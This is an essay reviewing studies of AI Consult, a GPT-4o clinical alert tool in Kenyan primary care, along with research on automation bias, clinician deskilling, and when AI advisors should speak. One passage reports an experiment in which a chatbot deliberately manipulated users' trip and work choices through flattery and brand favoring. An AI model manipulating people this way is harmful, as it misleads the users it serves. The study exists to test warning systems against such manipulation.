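The first version of AI Consult, introduced in February 2024, gave advice only on request. Clinicians pressed a button in the patient's record, chose what they wanted feedback on, and read a response from OpenAI's GPT-4o. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) reports that clinicians used it in about 60% of visits. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) gives a lower average of 46.8% for July to September 2024, although seven of the 16 clinics had passed 60% by September.

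Interviews with staff suggested one reason for the gap. *A Mixed-Methods Evaluation of Clinician Experiences and Adoption Patterns* found that clinicians' use of the button depended partly on how complex they thought the case was. It warns that overconfident clinicians will underuse a tool that waits for them to ask.

Clinicians who did ask the AI for advice often made no changes. In the safety review by Agweyu and colleagues, doctors examined 1,469 visits in which clinicians had pressed the button and found no resulting change in 62% of them. In 362 visits, clinicians kept a potentially harmful plan despite helpful advice from the AI.

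The reviewers also judged 115 of the AI's responses (7.8%) potentially harmful, and clinicians at least partly adopted 67 of those (58%). By contrast, the AI's advice reduced or removed the risk in only 22% of the 547 visits where the clinician's first notes had raised a safety concern. These figures don't show that clinicians preferred bad advice, because following it, unlike following good advice, often required no change of plan. When the researchers went back over the most serious cases, they found that the AI had mostly failed to object to something already in the clinician's notes, so the clinician could "follow" the advice by doing nothing.

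In January 2025, Penda replaced the button with checks that run in the background of every visit. The AI reviews the notes at several stages, from the patient's first complaint to the treatment plan, and returns one of three colors:

- Green means no concerns and appears as a check mark.
- Yellow means a moderate concern and appears as a bell, which the clinician can open or ignore.
- Red means a safety-critical concern and appears as a pop-up, which the clinician must view and acknowledge before continuing.

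Even a red alert is not a hard stop, because the clinician can acknowledge it and keep the original plan.

The messages are longer than usability guidelines recommend. OpenAI's *Pioneering an AI clinical copilot with Penda Health* (2025) reproduces one about a patient whose blood test showed anemia but whose only diagnosis was tonsillitis. The message takes about 95 words to say that the clinician has overlooked the anemia and should look for its cause. The clinician then added iron deficiency anemia to the diagnosis.

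### Getting the timing and thresholds right

Penda first ran the checks when the clinician sent the patient to another room, such as the laboratory or pharmacy. This is a natural pause in the visit, but by then the clinician had often explained the plan to the patient and felt uncomfortable taking it back. Penda therefore moved the checks to when the clinician finishes typing in a field, such as the diagnosis, and leaves it. This is a smaller breakpoint, but it comes while the decision is still open.

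Some clinicians wrote their notes after the patient had gone to collect the drugs, so nothing triggered by the record could have reached them in time. Penda coached them to write during the visit, which was a major change for some.

The new trigger could set off a loop of red alerts. An alert about one field could appear while the clinician was typing in the next. To acknowledge it, the clinician had to click out of the second field, which the software treated as a sign that the field was finished. It then checked the half-written notes, found them incomplete and raised another red alert. Engineers fixed this by making the software ignore clicks that acknowledged an alert when deciding whether a field was finished.

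Penda's staff set the threshold for a red alert in words instead of numbers, by describing each color in the model's instructions and giving examples. Early versions raised red alerts for missing vital signs, such as temperature and pulse, and for gaps in the patient's history. Penda kept the vital signs alerts red because so many later decisions depend on those readings. Korom and colleagues thought the requests for more history were reasonable, but meeting them all would have required far more documentation than was practical, so Penda loosened the threshold. It also stopped alerts about missing blood pressure readings for children, which its clinics do not routinely take.

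The first design had only red pop-ups. Penda added the yellow bell because many useful suggestions did not justify an interruption. It added the green mark because clinicians who saw nothing on the screen lost time waiting in case an alert was still coming.

After the launch, Penda's staff sat in on visits and found that responses had slowed because so many clinicians were using the system at once. Engineers cut the average response time to under three seconds. Penda had chosen GPT-4o partly for its speed, because it had found that clinicians were more likely to use quick advice than better-reasoned advice from slower models.

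### Visits "left in red"

Penda tracked the share of visits "left in red" to find out whether clinicians acted on the alerts. A visit was left in red if the last check in at least one category was red. If a clinician changes the plan after a red alert, the AI checks the new plan and will probably return yellow or green. A visit stays red if the clinician does not see the alert, does not read it or disagrees with it.

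This measure avoids two weaknesses of override rates. It is based on what the final record contains rather than on which button the clinician clicked, and it has a baseline because Penda ran AI Consult in shadow mode for clinicians who did not have it.

At first, showing the alerts made little difference. When Penda gave the tool to half its clinicians at the end of January 2025, those with it and those without it both left 35–40% of visits in red. Penda's reviewers thought the red alerts were generally good, so in March its managers began coaching. Respected colleagues at each clinic explained how they used the tool, and training sessions covered real cases in which a red alert had improved care. Each clinician also saw their own left-in-red rate and how it compared with their colleagues' rates, which surprised many of them.

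The rate fell to 20% among clinicians with the tool and stayed at about 40% among the others. Coaching may not explain the whole drop, because Penda had also made the tool faster and the alerts more reliable. The best tenth of clinicians went from leaving 20% of visits in red to leaving none, but those with the highest rates got worse toward the end.

Clinicians also began to trigger fewer alerts. The share of visits in which the first check in at least one category was red fell from 45% to 35% with the tool, but stayed at 45–50% without it. Korom and colleagues take this as a sign that clinicians were learning to avoid common mistakes.

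However, both measures rely on the AI's judgment. Clinicians can clear a red alert by correcting a mistake, but also by writing whatever makes the alert go away. If the alert is wrong, they should leave it red. One clinician complained of getting red alerts for prescribing injections even after noting that the patient was vomiting and could not keep pills down.

### Fewer errors in the 2025 study

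Korom and colleagues used this rollout to study the tool's effects. Penda had randomly chosen which clinicians in each of 15 clinics would have it. The paper reports 39,849 visits in total, but its two groups add up to 39,579. A panel of 108 doctors rated the notes from 5,666 of the visits without knowing which clinicians had the tool.

From March onward, clinicians with AI Consult made 32% fewer errors in taking the patient's history, 10% fewer in choosing tests, 16% fewer in diagnosis and 13% fewer in treatment than those without it. The published figures imply that about 50% of visits with the tool had a treatment error, compared with 57% without it, and that about 29% had a diagnostic error, compared with 35%. In February, before the coaching, treatment errors were only 4% lower with the tool, a difference that could be due to chance.

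Those error rates are very high, and the raters often disagreed about what counted as an error. When two doctors rated the same visit, kappa was only 0.22 to 0.29. Random disagreement tends to hide a difference between groups when raters don't know which group a visit belongs to, so it probably did not create this one. But it makes the absolute number of errors uncertain.

The ratings can also be used to test the three colors. The table shows how often the doctors found an error in each part of the visit, by the color of the AI's last check on that part. It includes visits in which the clinician could not see the color.

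| Last check | History | Tests | Diagnosis | Treatment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 33% | 29% | 46% | 68% |
| Yellow | 23% | 33% | 35% | 54% |
| Green | 15% | 31% | 21% | 34% |

The colors were informative for history, diagnosis and treatment, but not for tests. Even so, the doctors found an error in a third of the treatment plans that the AI had marked green. A clinician who took green as approval would have missed those errors, though the study did not measure whether clinicians checked less carefully after seeing it.

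The median visit lasted 16.4 minutes with AI Consult and 13.0 without it, and the gap was widest in visits with many checks. The tool prevented one treatment error in about every 14 visits, so if every visit took the extra 3.4 minutes, preventing each error would have taken about 48 minutes of clinicians' time. The tool also prevented other kinds of error in that time.

Eight days after their visit, 3.8% of patients in the AI group said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of those in the other group. That difference could easily be due to chance, and only about 39% of patients answered the follow-up call.

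Penda also reviewed 12 reports of harm or possible harm and found no case in which the AI's advice had caused the harm. One patient, a young adult with chest pain and a fast heartbeat, died after the tool logged several red alerts in shadow mode, where the clinician could not see them. An infant with low oxygen also died early in the rollout. The AI had recommended oxygen in red alerts, but the clinician may never have seen them. In three other cases the AI missed the problem, including a prescription for a drug that is unsafe in early pregnancy.

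OpenAI, whose model the tool uses, funded the study and took part in the analysis, and several of its employees are among the authors.

### No clear benefit to patients in the 2026 trial

The randomized trial by Agweyu and colleagues tested whether patients did better when clinicians had AI Consult. It began in April 2025, four days after the earlier study ended, and enrolled 9,691 patients of 103 clinical officers, about half of whom had AI Consult. The Gates Foundation funded the trial. OpenAI gave Penda computing credits and technical advice for developing the tool but had no role in the trial. Two of the trial's authors hold stock options in Penda.

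The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days. This included returning with unresolved symptoms, needing emergency care, and safety problems such as a missed diagnosis or death. Researchers phoned the patients twice, and a panel of Kenyan family physicians decided which cases counted as failures without being told which group each patient was in.

Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) in the AI group and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) in the other group. The odds ratio, which compares the odds of failure in the two groups, would be about 1.08 without adjustment. After adjustment it was 0.77, and a value below 1 means lower odds of failure with AI Consult. The plausible range was 0.55 to 1.08, so the result was also compatible with no effect. NPR's report of a "23% decrease in treatment failures" refers to the adjusted figure.

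The two figures can point in opposite directions because the groups were spread unevenly across the clinics. The researchers randomized clinicians, not patients, and some clinicians saw many more patients than others. As Agweyu and colleagues show, the Zimmerman clinic contributed 1,088 patients to the AI group and 401 to the other, while the Pipeline clinic contributed 90 and 585. If treatment fails more often at the clinics where most patients were in the AI group, the raw totals will make the tool look worse than it is. An invented example with two clinics shows how:

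| | Failures without the tool | Failures with the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic with sicker patients | 16 of 400 (4.0%) | 33 of 1,100 (3.0%) |
| Clinic with healthier patients | 11 of 1,100 (1.0%) | 3 of 400 (0.75%) |
| Both clinics | 27 of 1,500 (1.8%) | 36 of 1,500 (2.4%) |

Within each clinic, the treatment failure rate is a quarter lower with the tool, but when the clinics are combined it is a third higher. The adjusted figure is the better estimate because adjustment compares patients within the same clinic, and in the trial it also allowed for differences between clinicians. Results favored the tool at 14 of the 16 clinics, but these are not independent confirmations because the statistical model pulls each clinic's estimate toward the average.

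Even a real reduction of a quarter would have been hard to detect. With a 2% failure rate, a group of this size would have about 93 failures, and cutting them by a quarter would leave the AI group with about 70, or 23 fewer. But in 19 trials out of 20, two groups with the same risk would differ by up to about 27 failures by chance, and differences between clinicians would widen that range.

Agweyu and colleagues designed the trial to detect a halving of failures, from 2% to 1%, which was a lot to expect. If every failure came from a treatment error, and the tool prevented 13% of those errors as in the 2025 study, the failure rate would have fallen only to about 1.7%. The tool could have done better if it mainly prevented the most harmful errors. But many patients in primary care recover whatever the clinician does, as one of the researchers points out in the University of Birmingham's *AI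 clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*.

In a sample of 2,000 visits, the panel did rate the AI group's notes higher for diagnosis, treatment plan and completeness, with odds ratios of about 1.7 for each. Visits took a median of 11 minutes in both groups, so the large increase in visit time in the earlier study did not recur.

### How clinicians answered the red alerts

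The trial's panel also reviewed 1,000 red alerts. It rated the advice definitely safe and appropriate in 49.4% of them and mostly so in 42.4%, a total of 91.8%. It rated the advice in 4.2% unsafe or inappropriate to some degree and was neutral about the rest.

Clinicians fully followed 19.5% of the alerts, partly followed 57.3% and did not follow 23.2%. The panel considered their response justified in only 28.4% of cases. The advice was mostly sound, and the panel thought clinicians should have acted on more of it. In the studies of drug alerts, by contrast, doctors were often right to override because many of the alerts were irrelevant.

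Advice can be safe and appropriate without pointing to a real mistake, so the 91.8% figure is not the alerts' positive predictive value. In the 2025 study, doctors who had not seen the alerts found a diagnostic error in fewer than half of the visits whose last diagnosis check was red. Njeri told NPR that she finds the advice helpful about half the time and that the rest is seldom wrong. Some of the advice that clinicians did not follow may have been reasonable but unnecessary.

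### Better care or better notes

The two studies would be consistent if AI Consult improves care but the trial was too small to show the benefit to patients. In both studies, blinded doctors rated clinicians' decisions higher when they had the tool. In the 2025 study, diagnostic errors fell about twice as much in visits where the AI raised a red alert about the diagnosis, as one would expect if the alerts caused the reduction. Clinicians with the tool also prescribed the wrong drugs less often, which longer notes alone would not explain.

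The less favorable interpretation is that the tool mainly improved the notes. The raters in the 2025 study saw only what clinicians had written, and AI Consult prompted clinicians to write more. By the end, the typical note was about 600 characters long for clinicians with the tool and 490 for those without it. The largest improvement was in history-taking, where raters can't tell an unrecorded question from one the clinician never asked. AI models' ratings of the same kind of notes showed larger reductions in treatment errors than the doctors' ratings did. Korom and colleagues acknowledge that clinicians may have been writing in ways that suit an AI reader.

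Some results from the trial support this second interpretation. The researchers found no significant improvement in how clinicians used antibiotics for fever, prescribed for malaria, or diagnosed and treated high blood pressure. Several of these comparisons involved few patients, so they could have missed real improvements. Spending on antibiotics did fall by about 15 cents per patient, more than the four cents it cost to run the AI.

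Treatment failure may also be a poor measure of good prescribing. In the 2025 study, 7.9% of patients who had been given inappropriate drugs went elsewhere for care, compared with 12.3% of those given only appropriate ones. Some in the second group may have been looking for antibiotics they had expected but not received. If some patients in the trial came back for the same reason, a clinician who rightly withheld an antibiotic after an alert could have had more patients counted as treatment failures.

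Coaching is another possible explanation. The 2025 study found a clear reduction in treatment errors only after Penda began coaching, whereas the trial added no incentives to use the tool, which might have weakened the tool's effect. But the trial started so soon afterward that many clinicians had probably just been coached. Some clinicians in the comparison group had probably used AI Consult too, and if they had learned from it, the difference between the groups would have shrunk.

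The studies suggest that AI Consult probably improved clinicians' decisions modestly, though likely by less than the ratings of their notes indicate. They don't establish whether patients benefited. The trial's results make it unlikely that AI Consult halved treatment failures, but a reduction of a quarter would still prevent about 2,000 failures a year across the network's 400,000 annual visits.

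Bilal Mateen, one of the trial's authors, told NPR that detecting a meaningful difference would take about 139,000 patients. The 2025 study gathered about 40,000 eligible visits in eleven weeks, so Penda could reach 139,000 in roughly nine months if it could also follow up nearly all of the patients. If Penda coached a random half of the clinicians who had the tool, it could also find out how much of the benefit depends on the alerts and how much on managers making sure clinicians act on them.

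## Whether real-time advice breeds over-trust

Penda coached its clinicians to leave fewer red alerts unresolved. That helps patients when the alerts are right, but reviewers in the later trial rated about 4% of red alerts unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. A clinician who had learned to obey alerts would follow those too. People can also trust an advisor so much that they miss problems it doesn't mention, or lose the skill to work without it.

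### How more acceptance can mean worse decisions

Suppose an advisor disagrees with doctors' plans in 100 cases. The advisor is right in 40 and the doctors are right in 60. At first the doctors judge each alert on its merits. Then the hospital presses them to accept more advice.

| | Doctors ignore all advice | Doctors judge each alert | Doctors under pressure to accept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good advice accepted | 0 of 40 | 30 of 40 | 38 of 40 |
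| Bad advice accepted | 0 of 60 | 6 of 60 | 42 of 60 |
| Acceptance rate | 0% | 36% | 80% |
| Right decisions | 60 | 84 | 56 |

Under pressure, the doctors accept more than twice as much advice but make fewer right decisions than they would with no advisor. They accept 8 more pieces of good advice and 36 more pieces of bad advice than they would without pressure. The pressure would still do more good than harm if ignoring good advice were more than 4.5 times as harmful as following bad advice. The ratio was five in the earlier prescribing example, so the benefit there would only slightly outweigh the harm.

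Wrong advice can lower accuracy by less than correct advice raises it. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, a 2025 study of people reading X-rays, accuracy rose by 13.4 percentage points when the AI was right and fell by 4.8 when it was wrong. At those rates, the feedback would improve accuracy overall if the AI were right more than 26% of the time. Students gained 13.0 points from correct feedback and lost 9.6 from incorrect feedback, so the AI would have to be right more than 42% of the time to improve their accuracy overall.

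### Doctors given wrong advice

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all right, to build trust, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong. The least experienced radiologists rated 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82% and 46%. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of AI and clinical reasoning, points out that the AI was simulated, so the figures may not apply to a real product.

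More recent trials have used language models. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan. All had taken a 20-hour AI course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, about 70% did.

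For half of the physicians, the researchers planted errors in three of the six recommendations. These physicians scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for those who received error-free advice. They put the right diagnosis first in 76% of cases, compared with 91%. If the planted errors affected only the three cases that contained them, the gap in reasoning scores on those cases was about 23 points. But the trial had no group without AI, so some of the gap may be the benefit of good advice, and the physicians with flawed advice may have done no worse than they would have alone.

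*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) compared doctors' diagnoses with and without an AI assistant. Thirteen Spanish family doctors held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients whose conditions were hard to diagnose. In some consultations, the assistant listened and displayed possible diagnoses and questions to ask, updating them as the conversation went on. Doctors could name up to three diagnoses. The adjusted rate at which they included the right one was 74.6% with the assistant and 62.3% without it.

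The assistant also ran in the background of the unaided consultations, as in shadow mode. When its leading suggestion was wrong, doctors who could see it put the same wrong diagnosis first 55.8% of the time, compared with 38.8% for doctors who could not. The 17-point gap could be due to chance. But doctors often make the same mistake as an AI without seeing its suggestion, so a study that counts every match as obedience will exaggerate over-trust. One author is affiliated with Medsys AI, which makes the assistant.

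The form of the advice may also affect over-trust. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, gave 101 American radiologists 20 cases, with or without advice from GPT-4. Those who got advice saw either a single diagnosis, a ranked list of five, or a single diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. When the top diagnosis was wrong, radiologists gave the same answer 63–80% of the time with the list, 25–31% with the single diagnosis and 30% with the reasoning. The list was associated with more copying even though doctors are trained to list alternatives to avoid fixing on one diagnosis too early.

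GPT-4 was wrong in only four to seven of the 20 cases, depending on the format, so these rates could depend heavily on the particular cases. Radiologists who saw the reasoning were the most accurate, 12 percentage points above those without AI, but GPT-4 was also right more often in that format. The advantage held in one analysis that adjusted for this, but not in another limited to cases where all three formats were equally right or wrong.

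Experience partly protects people from over-trusting advice. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (2025), nine readers looked for bulging blood vessels in brain scans. When the AI raised a false alarm, inexperienced readers rated 23% of scans as unremarkable, compared with 63% without the AI. Very experienced readers rated 63% as unremarkable either way. In the mammography experiment, by contrast, experience only reduced the damage.

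Some studies found doctors more skeptical. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* (2026) studied screening where a second reader checks the first reader's opinion. When the first opinion was wrong, second readers had about twice the odds of reaching the right decision if it came from an AI rather than a person. Final accuracy was still lower with the AI as first reader (80.8%, compared with 85.0%), because the AI raised more false alarms. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a trial in real clinics, found no systematic difference between the notes of doctors who had the chatbot's help and those of doctors who did not. This is evidence against wholesale copying, but the trial did not test what doctors did when the chatbot was wrong.

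### Problems the advisor does not mention

Unlike a wrong suggestion, a missed problem leaves doctors with no advice to inspect. In a study described in AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, radiologists' median sensitivity fell from 71% to 39% when the AI failed to identify a cancer. They also looked at those images less, with fewer and shorter fixations.

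An AI can cause a loss of this size and still help overall. Suppose it flags 90 of 100 cancers, and radiologists find 39% of the remaining ten instead of the 71% they would find alone. They then miss about three more of those ten. The AI makes up for this if it helps them find at least four more of the 90 it flagged. If it flags only 50, radiologists miss 16 more of the other 50, and the AI has to help them find at least 17 more of those it flagged. Judging an advisor that misses many problems only by the ones it catches therefore understates its risk.

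Selective advising and green check marks like Penda's can add to this risk.

### Answering instead of admitting doubt

A doctor who is unsure of a dose can look it up or call a pharmacist, but only if they notice that they are unsure. In the film-question experiments by Marcoccia and colleagues, in which the AI was almost always wrong, access to it made people far less likely to decline to answer. It also raised their average confidence rating from 29.6 to 75.9, even though they got fewer answers right.

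Paying people for correct answers and charging them for wrong ones had a similarly small effect on how often they said "I don't know" with and without AI advice. The researchers had expected the money to make people more willing to say it, and the advice to weaken that effect. When advice appeared automatically and wrong answers cost money, people declined to answer 7% of the time, compared with 39% for people without AI. The money did make people who saw the advice more careful about it. They got 14% of the questions right, twice as many as people who saw the same advice with no money at stake.

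Several newer models often answered most of these questions correctly, so trusting an AI on them would usually make more sense than it did here. The participants also had no professional knowledge to rely on. But the rise in confidence matters for an advisor that interrupts, because a doctor who feels sure has less reason to check.

### Losing skill through regular use

Some of the most direct evidence on lost skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel through a camera. AI systems can mark possible growths live on the screen. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centers that introduced such a system in late 2021. The centers switched it on for some days and off for others, so the same doctors worked with and without it.

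The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before and after its introduction. The 19 doctors averaged almost 28 years' experience. They found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, in 28.4% of patients before the introduction and 22.4% afterwards. The odds of finding one, adjusted for patients' age and sex, fell by 31%.

This was a before-and-after comparison, and other things had changed. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, Venet Osmani pointed out that the number of colonoscopies had risen from 795 to 1,382, so the doctors may have been rushed or tired. Osmani also doubted that such experienced doctors could lose a skill within three months and suggested they might have changed their habits instead. Zhou's *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (2025) noted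 that the study did not report how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel, which could affect how much they found. The average number of advanced adenomas per patient did not change.

In a letter to the journal, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) argued that doctors may be reallocating their skills. A doctor who leaves the search for growths to the AI practices it less, but may pay more attention to viewing the whole bowel or deciding which growths matter. They argued that this change becomes unsafe when hospitals don't preserve the skills doctors need if the AI fails. They recommended regular practice with the AI switched off, and measuring separately how well doctors work with and without it. Budzyń and colleagues replied that they had meant to generate a hypothesis and that trials should now test whether the effect is real.

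A Norwegian trial has since found no such effect. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. Mori had also worked on the Polish study. The table shows how often doctors found a polyp at least 5 mm across.

| | Before AI | With AI | After its removal |
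|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group changed significantly between the first period and the last. For the experienced doctors, the plausible range ran from 24% lower odds of finding a polyp to 12% higher, so a fall as large as the Polish estimate is unlikely. The less experienced doctors are harder to judge, because three of them performed no more than 25 colonoscopies each after the AI was removed. The trial also had no comparison group that never used AI. *Reply to Henry and East* (2026), from the researchers behind another colonoscopy study, likewise reports no sign of lost skill, but the doctors in that study used AI throughout.

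Most trials of AI advice cannot detect a loss of skill. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, reviewed 274 randomized trials and found that only 51 dealt with changes in people's behavior over repeated use. They define four effects that researchers should measure. Suppose doctors make the right decision at these rates:

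- 80% if they have never had the advisor
- 90% the first time they use it
- 84% with the advisor after months of use
- 72% when it fails after months of use

The immediate effect is a gain of 10 points (90 − 80). The habituation effect, which comes from getting used to the advisor, is a loss of 6 points (84 − 90). Their sum is the global effect, a gain of 4 points over never having the advisor. The skilling effect is a loss of 8 points (72 − 80) that appears only when doctors have to work without the advisor.

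A trial that switched the advisor on and off at random for these doctors' patients would compare 84% with 72% and show a gain of 12 points, three times the true gain. If doctors learned from the advice instead, they would also do better without it, and the same trial would understate the benefit. Wang and Baiocchi propose randomly choosing when each person gains and loses the tool, with some people always having it and others never having it.

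### Making people think first

One remedy is to have people commit to their own answer before they see the advice. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested this design and two others, one that delayed the advice and one that gave it only on request. They call these designs cognitive forcing because the designs push people to think instead of just accepting an answer. In an online experiment with 199 people, the designs reduced reliance on wrong advice more than explanations did. But people rated the most effective designs worst, and the benefit was larger for those who enjoy effortful thinking.

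Cognitive forcing does not always work. *AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong et al., 2026) cites an experiment with 373 people in which three such designs failed to reduce the influence of AI recommendations on judgments about psychiatric patients' risk of violence. Deciding before seeing the AI's advice gives people an answer of their own to defend, but they can still abandon it. The people who read X-rays had decided before they saw the AI's feedback, and wrong feedback still made them less accurate.

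Writing down a plan also takes time. At 20 seconds each, doing so for all 10,000 prescribing decisions in the earlier example would take about 56 hours. Asking doctors to reflect only on the 670 decisions that triggered an alert would take less than four hours, but would not help with the 20 errors the advisor missed. Doctors in a hurry may also type anything just to clear the screen. Pilots have no time to write down a plan when they get a collision-avoidance command, because they should start to obey it within five seconds.

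Poonsiriwong and colleagues compared forced reflection with a quicker warning. Their system monitors a person's conversation with a chatbot and warns of manipulation, such as flattery or favoring a brand. They had 150 people plan a trip and research a work presentation with a chatbot that tried to steer their choices.

Without warnings, people followed 71.7% of the manipulative recommendations. A warning from an animated dog at the moment of manipulation cut this to 53.7%. When people also had to write a response to the warning, they followed 63.0%. That rate did not differ reliably from the rate with no warning or with the warning alone, so the experiment does not show that this forced reflection made the warning less effective. Each group had only about 30 people. Briefing people about manipulation beforehand did not significantly reduce compliance, with or without forced reflection.

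The simple warning changed people's choices without making them noticeably better at spotting manipulation. Across all groups, 80% of people never flagged a manipulative message. A warning system like this also interrupts people, so it could cause alert fatigue.

Another remedy is to show users how much to trust each piece of advice. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested this with 72 physicians in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. The physicians diagnosed six cases and could consult ChatGPT-5.1, whose advice contained planted errors in three of them. Half also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark, along with a traffic light and a numerical rating for each recommendation. Three other language models supplied the ratings. Physicians who saw these cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher than those without them, with a plausible range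 of 1.4 to 13.9.

This takes less effort than forced reflection and directs attention to the doubtful cases. But the other models may catch planted errors more easily than natural ones, since language models can miss the same errors. If all of them made the same mistake, a green light on it could increase over-trust. The trial also tested the cues together, so it cannot show which of them helped.

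### Teams of people and AI

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone combined 106 experiments in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024). On average, people with AI did better than people alone, but worse than the better of the person or the AI working alone. The losses were concentrated in decision-making tasks, while tasks that involved creating something looked more promising. Teams tended to gain when the person was better than the AI and to lose when the AI was better.

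If a team does worse than its AI would alone, people must have rejected some of the AI's correct advice. Over-trust therefore cannot explain these losses, and telling people to trust AI less could make them larger. People need to be able to tell good advice from bad. The doctors in the first table could do this until the hospital pressed them to accept more of it.

In the well-known trial *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024), access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve physicians' reasoning, although the model did well alone. Later experiments by Cusacovich and colleagues and by Spitzer and colleagues found gains of about 12 percentage points over unaided doctors. Those gains show that advice can help, but not that doctors with AI advice outperform the AI alone. In the Spanish experiment, the unaided doctors also could not look anything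 up, so the gain over ordinary practice might be smaller.

When an AI advises and a person decides, comparing how they do together with how the person does alone shows whether to introduce the advisor. Comparing their joint results with the AI's alone becomes more important as models improve, because each correct warning that a doctor dismisses then accounts for a larger share of the remaining harm.

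### Legal requirements

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The people overseeing a system must be able to stay aware of automation bias and to disregard or override the system's output. The Act does not prescribe a particular remedy for automation bias, such as having people decide before they see the system's advice. The rules for high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2026 at the earliest, but the European Commission proposed in November 2025 to postpone them. In the United States, some decision support software is not regulated as a medical device if clinicians can independently review the basis for its recommendations and do not have to rely primarily on them. The Food and Drug Administration, which revised its guidance on such software in January 2026, generally does not exempt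 software for time-critical decisions, because clinicians would not have time for that review.

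## Whether AI can judge the moment and how much to say

Any advisor that speaks without being asked has to recognize a good moment to do so. Prescribing software can react to a click on a drug's name, but an AI that follows a conversation or watches through a camera has no such signal and must work out when a person needs advice and how much to say.

### Joining a group chat

*When Should AI Chime In?* introduces PITCH, a benchmark that tests whether an AI can judge when to add a message to a typed group chat. Its 89 participants, in groups of two to four, discussed a research topic or planned a trip or event. Afterwards they wrote factual messages that an AI could usefully have added, such as how long the train from Boston to New York takes. Group members then marked the best turn for each message and the range of turns they would have accepted, or said that it should not appear at all.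 They made 1,091 judgments about 384 messages in 35 chats.

People in the same chat all agreed on the best turn for only 30% of messages, but for 77% there was at least one turn that everyone accepted. The researchers therefore checked whether a model's choice matched any participant's best turn, and whether it fell within anyone's acceptable range.

The study covered 15 models. In the live version, a model saw the chat one turn at a time and decided after each turn whether to post the message. It could not undo a post. In the other versions, it could see five turns ahead or the whole chat. Members of the public also did the live version.

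| Who placed the message | What they could see | Matched someone's best turn | Within someone's acceptable range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | The whole chat | 57.8% | 92.7% |
| Models | The chat so far and the next five turns | 22.4% | 52.2% |
| Models | The chat so far | 19.0% | 50.5% |
| Lay people | The chat so far | 23.7% | 53.7% |
| Random choice | Nothing | 3.7% | 25.5% |

When the models mistimed a live message, they almost always posted it too early. They posted 46.4% of messages before anyone's acceptable range had begun and only 1.0% after every range had ended. On average, they posted 27% of the way through a chat, while participants preferred a point about halfway through.

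Lay people were early less often (39.7%), but they matched the best turn only slightly more often than the models did. That gap could be chance, whether the number of lay placements was 192 or 331 (the paper gives both). The models also varied widely, from 6.2% to 32.8%, and the best one, Gemini 3.6 Flash, did better than the lay people. The task is hard partly because the participants who set the standard had already seen how the chat ended.

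### Why the models spoke too early

The researchers used another AI model to classify the reasons that 13 of the models gave for posting in the live version. In 92.8% of 4,349 runs, the only reason given was that the message fit the current point in the chat. In 0.14%, or about six runs, the explanation covered the option of waiting for a later turn. Hotel prices, for example, are relevant as soon as someone proposes a trip, but the group may not want them until it has chosen a city.

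The instructions may have encouraged this reasoning. The researchers told each model that it had information that could help the group, then asked at every turn whether to insert the message now. They never asked whether a later turn might be better, although the cost-benefit view requires that comparison. They did not test other instructions, so it is unclear how much adding that question would help. A model's written reasons may also differ from what determined its choice.

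Asking the same question at every turn also produces early errors. Suppose the acceptable range begins after 20 turns, and a model wrongly answers yes on 3% of the turns before that. The chance that it stays silent for all 20 is 0.97²⁰, or 54%, so it speaks too early in 46% of chats. Lowering that to 10% would require an error rate of about 0.5% per turn. An advisor that checks a doctor's screen every second has many more chances to make this mistake.

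In prescribing, an early warning is often better than a late one. But an advisor that mentioned the interaction with warfarin as soon as the doctor typed "urinary tract infection" would interrupt many doctors who were going to choose another drug. PITCH barely tests whether a model can tell when to say nothing, because participants rejected a message entirely in only 44 of their 1,091 judgments.

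### Noticing when a step is finished

In a physical task, an assistant can look for a visible event, such as a part clicking into place. Andrist and colleagues used recordings of people who had to tell a headset-based assistant when they were ready for the next instruction. For each of 1,179 steps, the researchers marked when the objects were in the correct final state. They then measured how much of the avoidable waiting each model would have eliminated:

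share of time saved = (time from the model's decision to the end of the step) ÷ (time from correct completion to the end of the step)

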